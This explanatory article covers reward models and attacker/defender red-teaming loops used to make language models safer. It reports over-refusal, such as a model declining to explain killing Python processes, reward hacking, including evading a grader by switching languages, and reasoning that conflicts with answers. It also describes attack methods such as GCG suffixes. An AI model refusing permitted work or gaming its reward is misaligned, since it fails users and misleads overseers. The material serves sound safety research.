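# Reward-model feedback in adversarial safety training, and whether its gains carry over to unseen prompts

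## What are the reward model, the defender and the failure prompt?

Adversarial safety training is a method for making a language model less likely to give harmful answers. A person or a second model looks for prompts that the language model answers badly. A reward model, which is another trained model, then scores each new answer to those prompts, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers hope the adjustment also helps on prompts nobody has tried yet.

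Papers use different names for these roles. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) describe an attacker that writes prompts, a defender that answers them and a model that judges whether the answers are unsafe. The defender is the language model being trained. A failure prompt is one that draws an unsafe answer from the current defender in at least some samples. The reward model guides training, while the judge is the classifier or language model that decides during evaluation whether a response was harmful. The two do similar work, and a research group may use the same classifier for both. Any blind spot in that classifier then harms the training and also keeps the evaluation from detecting the harm.

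### Tuning with human feedback

After its initial training on a vast amount of web text, a language model does little except continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B continuing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model supplies the right name, then goes on to mention senators, executive orders and the Gregorian calendar. A chat model responds to the same words with just two sentences.

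*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard three-step recipe for turning such a model into a chat assistant. OpenAI used it to make a family of models called InstructGPT. First, OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 prompts. Next, the contractors ranked the model's answers to about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. The last step used no new human answers or rankings. The language model answered prompts from a list of about 31,000, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifted the language model towards answers like those that scored well.

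Training uses a reward model because human judgements are slow and expensive to collect. Once fitted, the reward model can score any number of answers, but it reproduces the preferences of a particular group. Ouyang and colleagues say their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of their labellers and researchers, not to human values at large. The method worked for ordinary helpfulness. On prompts from customers whose data was not used in training, labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's about 85 per cent of the time.

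Imitation trains the model to match one fixed text, word by word. Lambert explains that reinforcement learning works on whole responses and also shows the model which ones to avoid, a signal that safety training relies on. He adds that human-feedback tuning is now only one part of the training that follows pretraining, alongside supervised instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

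Researchers adapt the recipe to safety by changing what the reward model measures. They can train the reward model on raters' judgments of which of two answers is more harmful, or they can use a classifier's estimate of the probability that an answer is safe as the reward. *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games* (Zheng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses the classifier.

### Gaps in the list of prompts

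Reinforcement learning improves a model's answers to the prompts it trains on, and to other prompts only as far as those gains carry over. Most of InstructGPT's prompts came from customers trying out OpenAI's models on a web page. Nearly half of the prompts in the reward model's data asked for a piece of writing, and about another tenth asked for brainstorming. Such prompts are a good record of what customers want, but they probably include little of what a hostile user would try.

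A longer list of prompts helps only up to a point. Zheng and colleagues argue that the prompts most worth training on depend on the model's current weaknesses, which change as the model improves, so a fixed list becomes outdated. They add that progress on a fixed list can stall because the reward model no longer distinguishes between the answers. Fixing one weakness also doesn't necessarily fix similar ones. Beutel and colleagues point out that hijacking a car and laundering money are both crimes, yet a defender that refuses to help with one may well help with the other.

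The alternative is to search for prompts that fail, which is called red teaming. *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019) ran an early version of the full loop on a classifier that flags offensive messages, rather than on a chatbot. Crowdworkers wrote offensive messages that they hoped the classifier would pass, the classifier was retrained on the ones it missed, and the workers tried again. Their average score fell from 4.56 successes out of 5 in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. When the workers could instead write replies inside a conversation, where a sentence that is innocent by itself can be cruel in context, the score rose to 2.89. So the retrained classifier had become hard to fool in the setting where people had attacked it, but was noticeably easier to fool in a slightly different one. *Red Teaming Language Models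 with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) replaced the human attackers with a language model. It wrote half a million questions for a chatbot of 280 billion parameters, and a smaller classifier marked 18,444 of the replies, or 3.7 per cent, as offensive. Later that year, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) went back to people and collected 38,961 attacks on Anthropic's models from 324 crowdworkers. The workers' judgements of which reply was more harmful were used to train a reward model, which was then used to train new chat models. About 80 per cent of the attacks came from some 50 of the workers, so even this collection mostly reflects the ideas of rather few people.

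### Failure is a matter of degree

A chat model picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. Ganguli and colleagues used this by showing the attacker two replies at each turn, which doubled the chances of catching a bad one. A defender struggles with a prompt, then, when some share of its answers to that prompt is unsafe. If the share is 5 per cent, a tester who tries the prompt once will miss the problem 95 per cent of the time, and one who tries it twenty times will still miss it about a third of the time. Even a share that small can matter, because users of a popular product will send the prompt more than twenty times.

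The share also depends on temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice of words is. Zheng and colleagues varied it from 0.1 to 1. A model trained only on supervised examples quickly became less safe when the temperature was too low or too high.

The usual summary figure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack prompts that draw a response the judge labels harmful. On 2,000 prompts from Anthropic's collection of human attacks, that supervised-only model had an ASR of about 30 per cent, and ordinary human-feedback tuning lowered it to about 11 per cent. ASR doesn't measure how failures are spread across prompts. With one answer per prompt, an ASR of 10 per cent could mean that every prompt fails one time in ten, or that a tenth of the prompts fail every time. Training is easier in the first case, because the defender already produces good answers that the reward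 model can pick out. If a prompt fails every time, there may be no good answer to reinforce.

The figure is also only as accurate as the classifier that judges the replies. Perez and colleagues warn that a flawed classifier can flag harmless replies, which people can check afterwards, or miss harmful ones, which is worse because nobody then looks at them. Lowering the threshold for calling a reply harmful catches more harmful replies but also flags more harmless ones.

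### One prompt through the cycle

Suppose that in one round the attacker tries many requests on the defender, including "Write me a glowing reference from a landlord I never had." The defender answers this request ten times, refusing in seven answers and writing the letter in three, with a made-up name and phone number. The judge flags those three answers, and the prompt is added to the training pool with an estimated failure rate of 30 per cent.

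Next, the defender writes a new batch of answers and the reward model rates each one. Suppose a forged letter gets 0.05 out of 1 for safety and a flat refusal gets 0.9. Another answer declines the forgery but offers to draft a note to the letting agent explaining that the tenant has never rented before. It also gets 0.9, because the safety score doesn't measure how much more useful it is than the flat refusal.

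Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023) at Meta dealt with this tie in *MART* by adding a second reward model for helpfulness. One example prompt asked for a tweet saying that a named person from San Francisco was on hard drugs. The defender's blunt refusal scored 0.91 for safety and 0.27 for helpfulness, and the researchers' selection rule excluded it from the training data. Another prompt asked what people might say to an accountant if they wanted to skip taxes. The defender's answer noted that skipping taxes is illegal and turned to legal ways of saving money. It scored 0.91 for safety and 0.85 for helpfulness, and was added to the training data.

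The update then makes the better-scoring answers to the landlord prompt more likely. Ge and colleagues fine-tuned the defender on the best of its own answers, while Zheng and colleagues used reinforcement learning.

In the retest, the defender gets the landlord prompt again and forges the letter once in ten tries. It has improved on this prompt, but we need to test it on others, such as a request for a reference from an invented employer, to find out whether the improvement carries over. The attacker then starts a new search because, as Ge and colleagues observe, each change to the defender's parameters may create new weaknesses.

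The retest needs harmless requests as well, because an assistant that refuses too much to be useful can also have an ASR near zero. If the defender now refuses to write a polite message asking a real former landlord for a reference, the training has produced over-refusal, the refusal of a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Lambert describes a case from 2023 in which a user asked Claude 2.1, a chat model from Anthropic, how to kill all Python processes on a server, which means stopping running programs. The model apologised and declined to give advice on harming processes. The training method is only one cause, according to Lambert. The developers' guidelines for the training data and the settings in which they deploy a model also affect what it refuses.

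### Two things that must carry over

Asking whether safety training generalises can mean asking about the reward model or about the defender. The reward model has to score answers correctly on prompts its human raters never saw, and the defender has to behave well on prompts that weren't in its training. One model can succeed at this while the other fails.

Suppose the raters had compared answers about insults and weapons but never about forged letters. The reward model might then give a forged reference a high score because it is fluent and courteous. Training on that score makes the defender better at forging, and this skill may generalise to references from employers. Now suppose the reward model scores every letter correctly, but the defender has only learned to refuse when the word "landlord" appears. It still forges references from employers, and a better reward model would not help,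 because the training included no prompts about employers for it to score. The first problem calls for more or better human comparisons, and the second for a wider range of training prompts.

Usually the reward model is not used after training, so a new user's prompt tests only the defender. Ganguli and colleagues also built systems that used it to choose replies. The language model wrote 16 drafts, the reward model ranked them by harmlessness, and the attacker saw only the best two. In this design the language model only has to write a decent draft now and then, but the reward model has to rank replies to unseen prompts while the user waits. These systems were the hardest to attack at every model size, though they tended to stay harmless by being evasive. This result needs some discounting because it rests on harmlessness scores from the same sort of reward model that chose the drafts, which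 gave these systems an advantage.

A more direct way to check a reward model is to compare its scores with those of a second one that is not used in training. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues split a set of human preferences in half, fitted a reward model to each half and trained a language model against only one of them. Scores from both reward models rose until about 150,000 training samples, after which further gains on the one used in training no longer appeared on the other.

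## How does a reward model turn a response into a training signal?

A response that forges a landlord's reference might score 0.05 for safety, and a flat refusal might score 0.9. Human raters seldom supply such scores, so researchers have to derive them from the raters' choices between answers.

### From choices to scores

The standard tool for this is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score, and that the gap between two scores determines how often people prefer one answer to the other. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, write it as

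$$P(y \succ y' \mid s) = \sigma\big(R(y \mid s) - R(y' \mid s)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $s$ is the prompt, $y$ and $y'$ are two answers to it, and $R(y \mid s)$ is the score of answer $y$. The left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers $y$ to $y'$. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two answers have equal scores, raters prefer each one half the time, and if one scores 2 points higher, they prefer it about 88 per cent of the time.

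To train the reward model, researchers take each comparison, call the preferred answer $y_w$ and the other $y_l$, and compute the loss

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(R(y_w \mid s) - R(y_l \mid s)\big)$$

Suppose a rater prefers the flat refusal to the forged letter. The loss is 0.13 if the reward model scores the refusal 2 points higher, 0.69 if it scores them equally, and 2.13 if it scores the letter 2 points higher. Training adjusts the reward model to lower the average loss over all comparisons, so the largest corrections come from the pairs it ranks wrongly.

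The loss depends only on the differences between scores for answers to the same prompt, so adding 10 to the score of every answer to one prompt would not change it. An answer to a prompt about weapons and an answer to a prompt about insults may therefore both score 3 without being equally safe.

### Reward minus a penalty

The next step is to train the defender to write answers that score well, without letting it drift too far from the model it started as. The usual objective is

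$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \xi,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s)}\left[ R(y \mid s) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid s)} \right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the defender, and $\pi(y \mid s)$ is the probability that it gives answer $y$ to prompt $s$. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is normally a frozen copy of the defender from before this training. $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over prompts drawn from a collection $\xi$ and over the defender's answers to them. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the defender's answers have moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets how heavily this movement is penalized. If the defender gives some answer ten times as often as the reference model does, the logarithm is 2.3. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the value Paulus and colleagues used, the reward for that answer falls by 0.23.

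The penalty is meant to keep the text readable. It also limits how far training can exploit mistakes in the reward model, a problem covered in a later section.

The objective has an exact solution, which depends heavily on $\beta$. It multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{R/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a defender initially forges the landlord's letter 30 per cent of the time, and a forgery scores 0.05 while any refusal scores 0.9. The best possible defender still forges the letter about 15 per cent of the time at $\beta = 1$, but only about once in 11,000 tries at $\beta = 0.1$. Under this solution, no reward can raise the probability of an answer that the reference model never gives, because that probability starts at zero.

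### Where the safety score comes from

The reward $R$ doesn't have to come from human comparisons. Developers have used at least four sources, which fail in different ways.

A scalar preference model, the Bradley-Terry reward model just described, can pick up qualities that are hard to write down, but it depends on raters having seen the right kinds of bad answer. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a case at OpenAI where they had not. Annotators rated four answers to each prompt from 1 to 7, and the researchers trained a reward model on the ratings. The first chat model trained against it achieved a "perfect" safety score but refused every harmless request in the test set. The annotators' data contained too few badly rated refusals of harmless requests, so the reward model had little data from which to learn to give such refusals low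 scores.

A classifier's estimate that an answer is safe takes less work to obtain, since it needs no new comparisons. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (Kim, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) used the Moderation API, which scores text from 0 to 1 for harms such as harassment, hate and violence. An answer got the full reward of 1 if its highest score was below 0.1, and otherwise got 1 minus that score. But this kind of reward covers only the harms the classifier scores.

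The third source is a language model that grades answers against a written rubric. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1 to rate how far each response served the attacker's goal, how harmful it was and how much detail it gave. A response counted towards the attacker's score only if it was on topic and either harmful or detailed. The defender received 1 minus that score. Developers can rewrite a rubric quickly, but a defender may learn to evade it. Switching languages was an easy way to do so, so the researchers gave zero reward when more than 30 per cent of the letters in an answer to an English request were non-Latin.

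OpenAI's rule-based rewards break the rubric into much smaller pieces. Mu and colleagues had noticed that language models are more accurate on narrow questions, such as whether a text contains an apology, than on rating an answer against a long policy. They therefore turned the policy into yes-or-no statements, which they call propositions: the answer contains a short apology, it criticises the user, it complies with the request. A grader model estimates the probability that each one is true, and the total reward is

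$$R_{\text{tot}}(p,c) = R_{\text{rm}}(p,c) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

where $p$ is the prompt, $c$ is the answer and $R_{\text{rm}}$ is the score from an ordinary reward model trained only on helpfulness. Each $\phi_i$ is a feature of the answer, such as the probability that it contains an apology, and $w_i$ is that feature's weight. $N$, the number of features, was between 18 and 23, depending on whether the prompt called for a plain refusal, a sympathetic refusal or an answer. The researchers generated examples of good and bad answers and fitted the weights so that an ideal refusal outscored a preachy one, and a preachy one outscored forbidden content. The fitting takes a few minutes on a laptop. They labelled just 518 answers by hand, to tune the grader's instructions. The method does need a capable grader: on those 518 answers, accuracy rose from 44 per cent with the smallest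 grader to 94 per cent with the largest.

In human evaluation, the rule-based model had an F1 score of 97.1, against 91.7 for the model trained on human safety ratings. F1 here is the harmonic mean of two percentages: the share of responses free of unsafe content and the share of harmless requests that the model didn't refuse. The rule-based model scored 97.3 and 97.0 on these, and the human-feedback model scored 100 and 84.7. The rule-based model's higher F1 therefore came entirely from refusing fewer harmless requests, as it produced unsafe content more often than the human-feedback model.

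F1 is also an imperfect summary of safety, because a model that gives more unsafe answers can score higher. A model trained only for helpfulness scored 95.8, higher than the human-feedback model, which was trained on human safety ratings. Yet on 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, only 69 per cent of the helpfulness-only model's answers were free of unsafe content, against 96 per cent for the rule-based model and 99.8 per cent for the human-feedback model. This grading used the same propositions as the rule-based model's training, but two outside classifiers ranked the three models in the same order. A developer that considers a harmful answer much worse than a needless refusal might reasonably prefer the human-feedback model, even though it has the lowest F1.

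OpenAI has used rule-based rewards since it launched GPT-4, according to its *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*. On the same page, OpenAI acknowledges that rules work poorly for subjective tasks such as essay writing, and that moving safety checks from people to AI can reduce human oversight.

Developers must decide which part of a response to score. Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the reward often covers only the answer. In *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) tested five reasoning models on 313 harmful requests. In one model, the reasoning and the answer conflicted on safety 26 per cent of the time, for example when the model planned to comply and then refused. In another, they never did. The researchers suggest answer-only rewards as a likely cause, but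 they compared finished models that differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate that cause. Their own training method also rewards the reasoning.

### Scoring answers against one another

Because scores on different prompts may not be comparable, many training methods compare each answer only with other answers to the same prompt. The most common is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The defender answers a prompt $G$ times, the reward model scores each answer, and the algorithm computes an advantage for each one:

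$$\hat{A}^{(g)} = \frac{r^{(g)} - \mu}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}$$

Here $r^{(g)}$ is the reward for answer $g$, $\mu$ is the group's average reward, $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The update makes the words of an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if its advantage is negative. An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network to predict the expected reward. GRPO uses the group average instead.

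Suppose the defender answers a prompt eight times, and each answer gets a reward of 1 if it is safe and 0 if it isn't. If one answer is unsafe, the average reward is 0.875, each safe answer has an advantage of about +0.38, and the unsafe one has about −2.65. If seven are unsafe, the single safe answer gets about +2.65 and each unsafe one about −0.38, because an answer with the rarer outcome always gets the stronger training signal.

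If all eight answers pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that such groups contribute no gradient, which means that the rewards give the defender no direction in which to change. If the defender fails on a prompt with probability $p$, and its answers are independent, the chance that a group of eight contains both outcomes is

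$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$$

| Failure rate on the prompt | Chance that eight answers include both outcomes |
|---|---|
| 5% | 34% |
| 30% | 94% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 99% | 8% |
| 99.9% | 0.8% |

At the top of the table, the missing signal mostly wastes computing time, since the defender already handles the prompt fairly well. At the bottom it is a serious problem, because the defender may learn nothing from the prompts it handles worst. With a failure rate of 99 per cent, it takes about 13 groups, or just over 100 answers, to get one mixed group on average. Kim and colleagues sampled eight answers per prompt and went through their prompts three times. With a pass-or-fail reward, such a prompt would have about a 79 per cent chance of producing no safe answer in all 24 attempts, unless training on other prompts had lowered its failure rate in the meantime.

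A graded score provides some training signal even when all eight answers are harmful. If their scores range from 0.02 to 0.06, the differences still produce nonzero advantages. But dividing by the standard deviation makes these small differences count as much as the difference between a pass and a fail. If the differences are mostly noise in the reward model, the defender is trained to fit that noise.

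The more direct remedy is to show the defender some good answers first. Kim and colleagues began with supervised training on about 3,600 examples, made by giving 1,000 harmful prompts to DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model, and collecting its reasoning and answers. They kept this stage light because a heavier version made the model's answers less varied, which left reinforcement learning with less to choose between. A supervised start isn't always necessary. When Mu and colleagues skipped the supervised safety examples and went straight to reinforcement learning, the model still became safe, though it refused more harmless requests. Their starting model probably already refused enough harmful requests for the rewards to reinforce that behavior.

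### Why refusing everything wins

Suppose the reward measures only safety, its maximum is 1, and any refusal earns the maximum. A defender that refuses every request then gets the highest possible average reward. A helpful answer to a harmless request can at best earn the same reward as a refusal, and it earns less if the classifier mistakenly flags it. The KL penalty offers limited protection because chat models can already refuse, and making a response more common adds little to the penalty if the reference model already gives it often.

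When Kim and colleagues trained on harmful prompts alone, the reward soon stopped rising, the responses became much shorter, and the model began to refuse harmless requests as well.

One solution is to include harmless requests in the training and penalise refusals of them. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does this with Self-RedTeam, a system in which a single language model plays both attacker and defender. Half of the 26,000 starting requests are harmless, and the attacker rewrites these to look suspicious. A classifier then labels whether the rewritten prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful and whether the response is a refusal. The defender's reward has one part for harm, worth $\pm r_{\text{harm}}$, and one for refusal, worth $\pm r_{\text{refusal}}$.

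| Prompt | Response | Harm part | Refusal part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | $+r_{\text{harm}}$ | $+r_{\text{refusal}}$ |
| Harmful | Harmless, but not a refusal | $+r_{\text{harm}}$ | $-r_{\text{refusal}}$ |
| Harmful | Harmful | $-r_{\text{harm}}$ | $-r_{\text{refusal}}$ |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | $+r_{\text{harm}}$ | $+r_{\text{refusal}}$ |
| Harmless | Refusal | $+r_{\text{harm}}$ | $-r_{\text{refusal}}$ |
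| Harmless | Harmful | $-r_{\text{harm}}$ | $+r_{\text{refusal}}$ |

On an even mix of harmful and harmless prompts, a defender that always refuses earns an average reward of $r_{\text{harm}}$, because its refusal rewards cancel out, while one that gets every case right averages $r_{\text{harm}} + r_{\text{refusal}}$. The attacker's outcome rewards are the reverse of the defender's, so it gains from provoking a needless refusal as well as from drawing out a harmful answer. It also earns a bonus when its rewritten prompt stays as harmful or as harmless as the original, which keeps the mix balanced.

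The second row of the table shows a problem with the scoring. For the landlord prompt, a response that only offers to draft an honest note to the letting agent does no harm, but it scores below a flat refusal if the classifier doesn't count it as a refusal.

TARS, a method from Kim and colleagues, uses a different reward for each kind of prompt. Responses to harmful prompts get the moderation score described earlier. Responses to harmless prompts get a score from a general reward model that measures how well they complete the task, so refusals score poorly. The researchers multiply either score by 1 if the response has the required format and by 0 if it doesn't. They choose some of the harmless prompts because they sound harmful, which stops the defender from relying on alarming words. Raising the proportion of harmful prompts makes the model safer but also makes it refuse more.

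*AlphaAlign* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) simplifies the safety part further. A refusal gets a fixed reward on a harmful prompt and an equal penalty on a harmless one. The system detects refusals by set phrases such as "Sorry, I can't comply". Answers to harmless prompts also get a bonus if they are more helpful than the group's average. The safety reward depends only on the prompt's label and whether the response contains a listed phrase, not on whether an answer to a harmful prompt contains anything harmful.

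### Putting two scores on one answer

Labels of this kind don't suit requests that could be innocent or dangerous depending on how much detail the answer gives. Developers would like to score each answer to such a request for both safety and helpfulness, and then they have to combine the two scores.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) show in *GDPO* that adding several rewards together before computing the advantage loses information. In their example, each group has two answers, scored by two pass-or-fail rewards. In one group, the first answer passes neither test and the second passes one, so the totals are 0 and 1. In the other, the second answer passes both, so the totals are 0 and 2. GRPO gives the same advantages in both groups, −0.71 and +0.71, although passing both tests is clearly better. (The formula given earlier would give −1 and +1, because this paper uses a slightly different standard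 deviation.) GDPO, the paper's method, normalises each reward separately and then adds the results, so the better answer gets +0.71 in the first group and +1.41 in the second. A final step rescales the advantages across the whole batch. The researchers tested the method on tool use, mathematics and programming, so their results aren't direct evidence about safety training.

Separate normalisation also fails to break one tie that matters a great deal for safety. Suppose two flat refusals pass on safety and fail on helpfulness, and one harmful answer does the reverse. All three totals are 1, so GRPO gives every response an advantage of zero. The paper gives this pattern of rewards as a case where GDPO keeps a signal. GDPO does keep one within each reward, but the two sets of advantages are exact opposites, so they cancel when added with equal weights.

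Giving safety a larger weight would break the tie, but Liu, Dong and colleagues found that weights often don't work as intended because a model tends to optimize whichever reward is easier to increase. They recommend making one reward conditional on the other. In safety training, that could mean counting helpfulness only when the safety score is above a threshold.

Bullwinkel and colleagues applied GDPO to safety training, mostly to benefit the attacker, which receives up to three rewards for each prompt it writes. The defender receives only one reward per request, for safety if the request is adversarial and for helpfulness if it is harmless, so the two rewards never conflict on the same response.

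OpenAI's safe-completion training, which it used for GPT-5 in 2025, multiplies the scores. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, define the reward for answer $i$ as

$$r_i = h_i \cdot s_i$$

where $s_i$ is a safety score and $h_i$ a helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1. The safety score is 1 for an answer that follows the policy, 0 for a severe violation and something in between for a minor one. Helpfulness can be direct, which means doing what the user asked, or indirect, which means explaining a refusal well or offering a useful alternative.

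For the landlord prompt, suppose the forged letter scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.05 for safety, a flat refusal scores 0.2 and 1, and an offer to write an honest note scores 0.7 and 1. Multiplying each pair gives rewards of 0.045, 0.2 and 0.7. Refusing everything is no longer the best policy, even on harmful prompts, because a flat refusal earns much less than the offer of an honest note. But the rule relies on the helpfulness model scoring refusals above zero. If a flat refusal scored zero for helpfulness, it would earn the same zero reward as a severe violation.

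The researchers adopted this design because training a model to refuse certain prompts had made it too sensitive to wording. In their example, OpenAI's earlier model o3 fully answered a neutrally worded technical question about setting off pyrotechnic material from a distance, but refused a request for the same information when the wording sounded more sinister. GPT-5 declined to give the figures and advised the user to follow published safety standards and work under a licensed pyrotechnician. To isolate the effect of the reward, the researchers also trained two otherwise matched models, one with refusal training and one with safe completions, and compared them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model was safer on requests with both innocent and dangerous uses, and about equally safe on openly malicious ones.

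### Judging pairs instead of single answers

All these rewards require a model to give each answer a numerical score. Paulus and colleagues argue against using a language-model judge this way. They cite earlier work in which such judges struggled to score answers on a consistent scale but did better at choosing between two. They think the problem is worse for safety, because there is often no correct score to check against and a defender can learn to exploit an inconsistent scale.

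In their system, AdvGame, the defender writes two answers to each prompt and a judge picks one. For a harmful request the judge picks the answer that better steers away from it towards safe, related information, and for a harmless request the more useful answer. The judge sees the original request but not the attacker's rewritten version, which gives the attacker fewer ways to manipulate the verdict. The defender then trains on the loss

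$$L_{\text{def}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

where $x$ is the attacker's prompt and the other symbols have the same meaning as before. This is the Bradley-Terry loss again, with $\beta$ times the log-ratio from the KL penalty in place of the score $R$. The defender learns from the choice directly, and no separate model has to produce a number. The technique is called direct preference optimisation (DPO).

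A choice between two answers contains less information than a pair of accurate scores, because it leaves out how much better the winner was. But it gives a signal on prompts where a pass-or-fail reward gives none. If both answers are forged letters, for example, both fail, but the judge still picks one. That signal may not help much, since it favours the milder forgery over the worse one and doesn't necessarily make a refusal more likely.

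Paulus and colleagues also trained a version in which the judge gives scores instead of comparing pairs. Pairwise judging produced the safer defender with one base model. With the other, the scored version was mostly safer but refused more harmless requests. The scored version also used GRPO instead of DPO, so the difference can't be attributed to the judging method alone.

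## How are failure prompts found and fed back into training?

A reward model can only score answers to prompts it is given. Perez and colleagues' attacker model wrote questions for a fixed chatbot, but a defender model's weaknesses change as it trains. Co-training therefore trains the attacker too. Researchers record which prompts drew unsafe answers, train the attacker to write more like them, train the defender on the results, and repeat.

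### Fine-tuning on selected answers

MART (Multi-round Automatic Red-Teaming), from 2023, is an early version of this loop. Ge and colleagues built both the attacker and the defender from one 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model, which they had fine-tuned on about 3,900 ordinary instructions and answers. They also compiled about 2,400 hostile prompts by hand, sorted them by topic and style of attack, and set aside roughly 700 for testing.

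In MART, the attacker first learns to write a hostile prompt with the same topic and style as one it is given. Each round, it starts from prompts that worked in the round before. For example, given a slangy prompt about smoking marijuana, it wrote one asking where to get ready-rolled joints for a concert. The defender answers the new prompts, and reward models score the answers for safety and helpfulness. The attacker then trains on prompts whose answers fall below a safety threshold, and the defender trains on answers that score well on both measures. Thresholds of 0.8 for safety and 0.4 for helpfulness worked best.

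Under this rule, only the attacker trains on a prompt that gets a single unsafe answer, because the defender has no good answer of its own to copy. Suppose the attacker writes ten variations on the landlord request and the defender forges the letter for three of them. The attacker trains on those three prompts, and the defender trains on whichever of the other seven answers pass both thresholds. The defender will stop forging the letter for the three prompts only if it generalises from those answers.

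Ge and colleagues supplemented the training data in two rounds. In the first round, when few answers passed, they generated extra answers by putting a written safety instruction before the prompt, a technique called context distillation. They stopped using it after that round because it no longer helped much and tended to make the improved defender overcautious. In the last round, they sampled several answers to each prompt at different temperatures, which gave the defender more chances to produce one good enough to train on.

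On two fixed test sets, the share of answers that the safety reward model scored as unsafe fell in every round. The bottom row of the table gives this share for the attacker's newest prompts.

| Prompts | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MART's own test set | 31.38% | 15.43% | 10.11% | 5.85% | 4.79% |
| Anthropic's test set | 26.73% | 15.05% | 9.99% | 7.31% | 6.92% |
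| Newest attacks | n/a | 29.74% | 31.89% | 20.33% | 10.21% |

The attacker kept up with the defender for one round. Between rounds 1 and 2, the defender's failure rate on both fixed sets fell by about a third, while the new attacks became slightly more successful. After that the attacker fell behind, and the researchers stopped at round 4 because it had become hard to collect enough training data. The defender still had weaknesses, giving unsafe answers to Anthropic's human-written prompts about 7 per cent of the time. Ge and colleagues suggest that further progress would need other attack methods or human attackers.

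These figures come from the same reward model that chose the training data. On MART's own test set, human reviewers found 17.2 per cent of answers unsafe before training and 8.0 per cent after, a reduction of 54 per cent, compared with 85 per cent according to the reward model. The reward model flagged nearly twice as many answers as the reviewers did before training, but fewer than they did afterwards. One would expect this pattern if the defender had partly learned to score well on the reward model rather than to be safe.

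How well the training appears to have carried over also depends on the judge. By the reward model's scores, failures fell less on Anthropic's prompts (74 per cent) than on MART's own (85 per cent), but by human reviewers' ratings they fell slightly more (60 per cent against 54). Both kinds of judge ranked the trained defender well ahead of the untrained one and behind ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Llama 2-Chat, in that order. The reward model was therefore reasonably good for ranking the models by safety, but it measured the size of the improvement poorly.

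Ge and colleagues also tried other attackers. A language model that they prompted with examples of attacks but never trained provoked the fewest failures and improved the defender least. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an automated method that attaches strings of odd, machine-optimised text to a prompt, provoked the most failures in round 1. It became much less effective once the defender had trained against it, and that training brought only a mediocre improvement on prompts in ordinary language. GCG's attacks all contained strings of odd text, which the defender could learn to recognise. An attacker's success rate is thus an unreliable measure of its value for training.

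Helpfulness appears to have fallen only slightly. The score on the researchers' own harmless prompts was 3 to 4 per cent lower in round 4 than in round 1, and the score on AlpacaEval, a public set of ordinary instructions, barely changed. Neither set was designed to include harmless requests that sound dangerous, so the results provide little evidence about over-refusal.

### Attacker and defender as players in a game

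Zheng and colleagues object that MART's supervised fine-tuning makes it difficult to balance the abilities of attacker and defender. Their alternative, Game-theoretical Preference Optimization (GPO), trains both models by reinforcement learning. The work first circulated in 2024 and appeared in the Findings volume of EMNLP, a conference on language processing, in 2025. It treats safety training as a game in which one player tries to raise a number and the other tries to lower it:

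$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\mu}\; J(\pi,\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta_{\text{div}}\,R_{\text{div}}(x)\Big]$$

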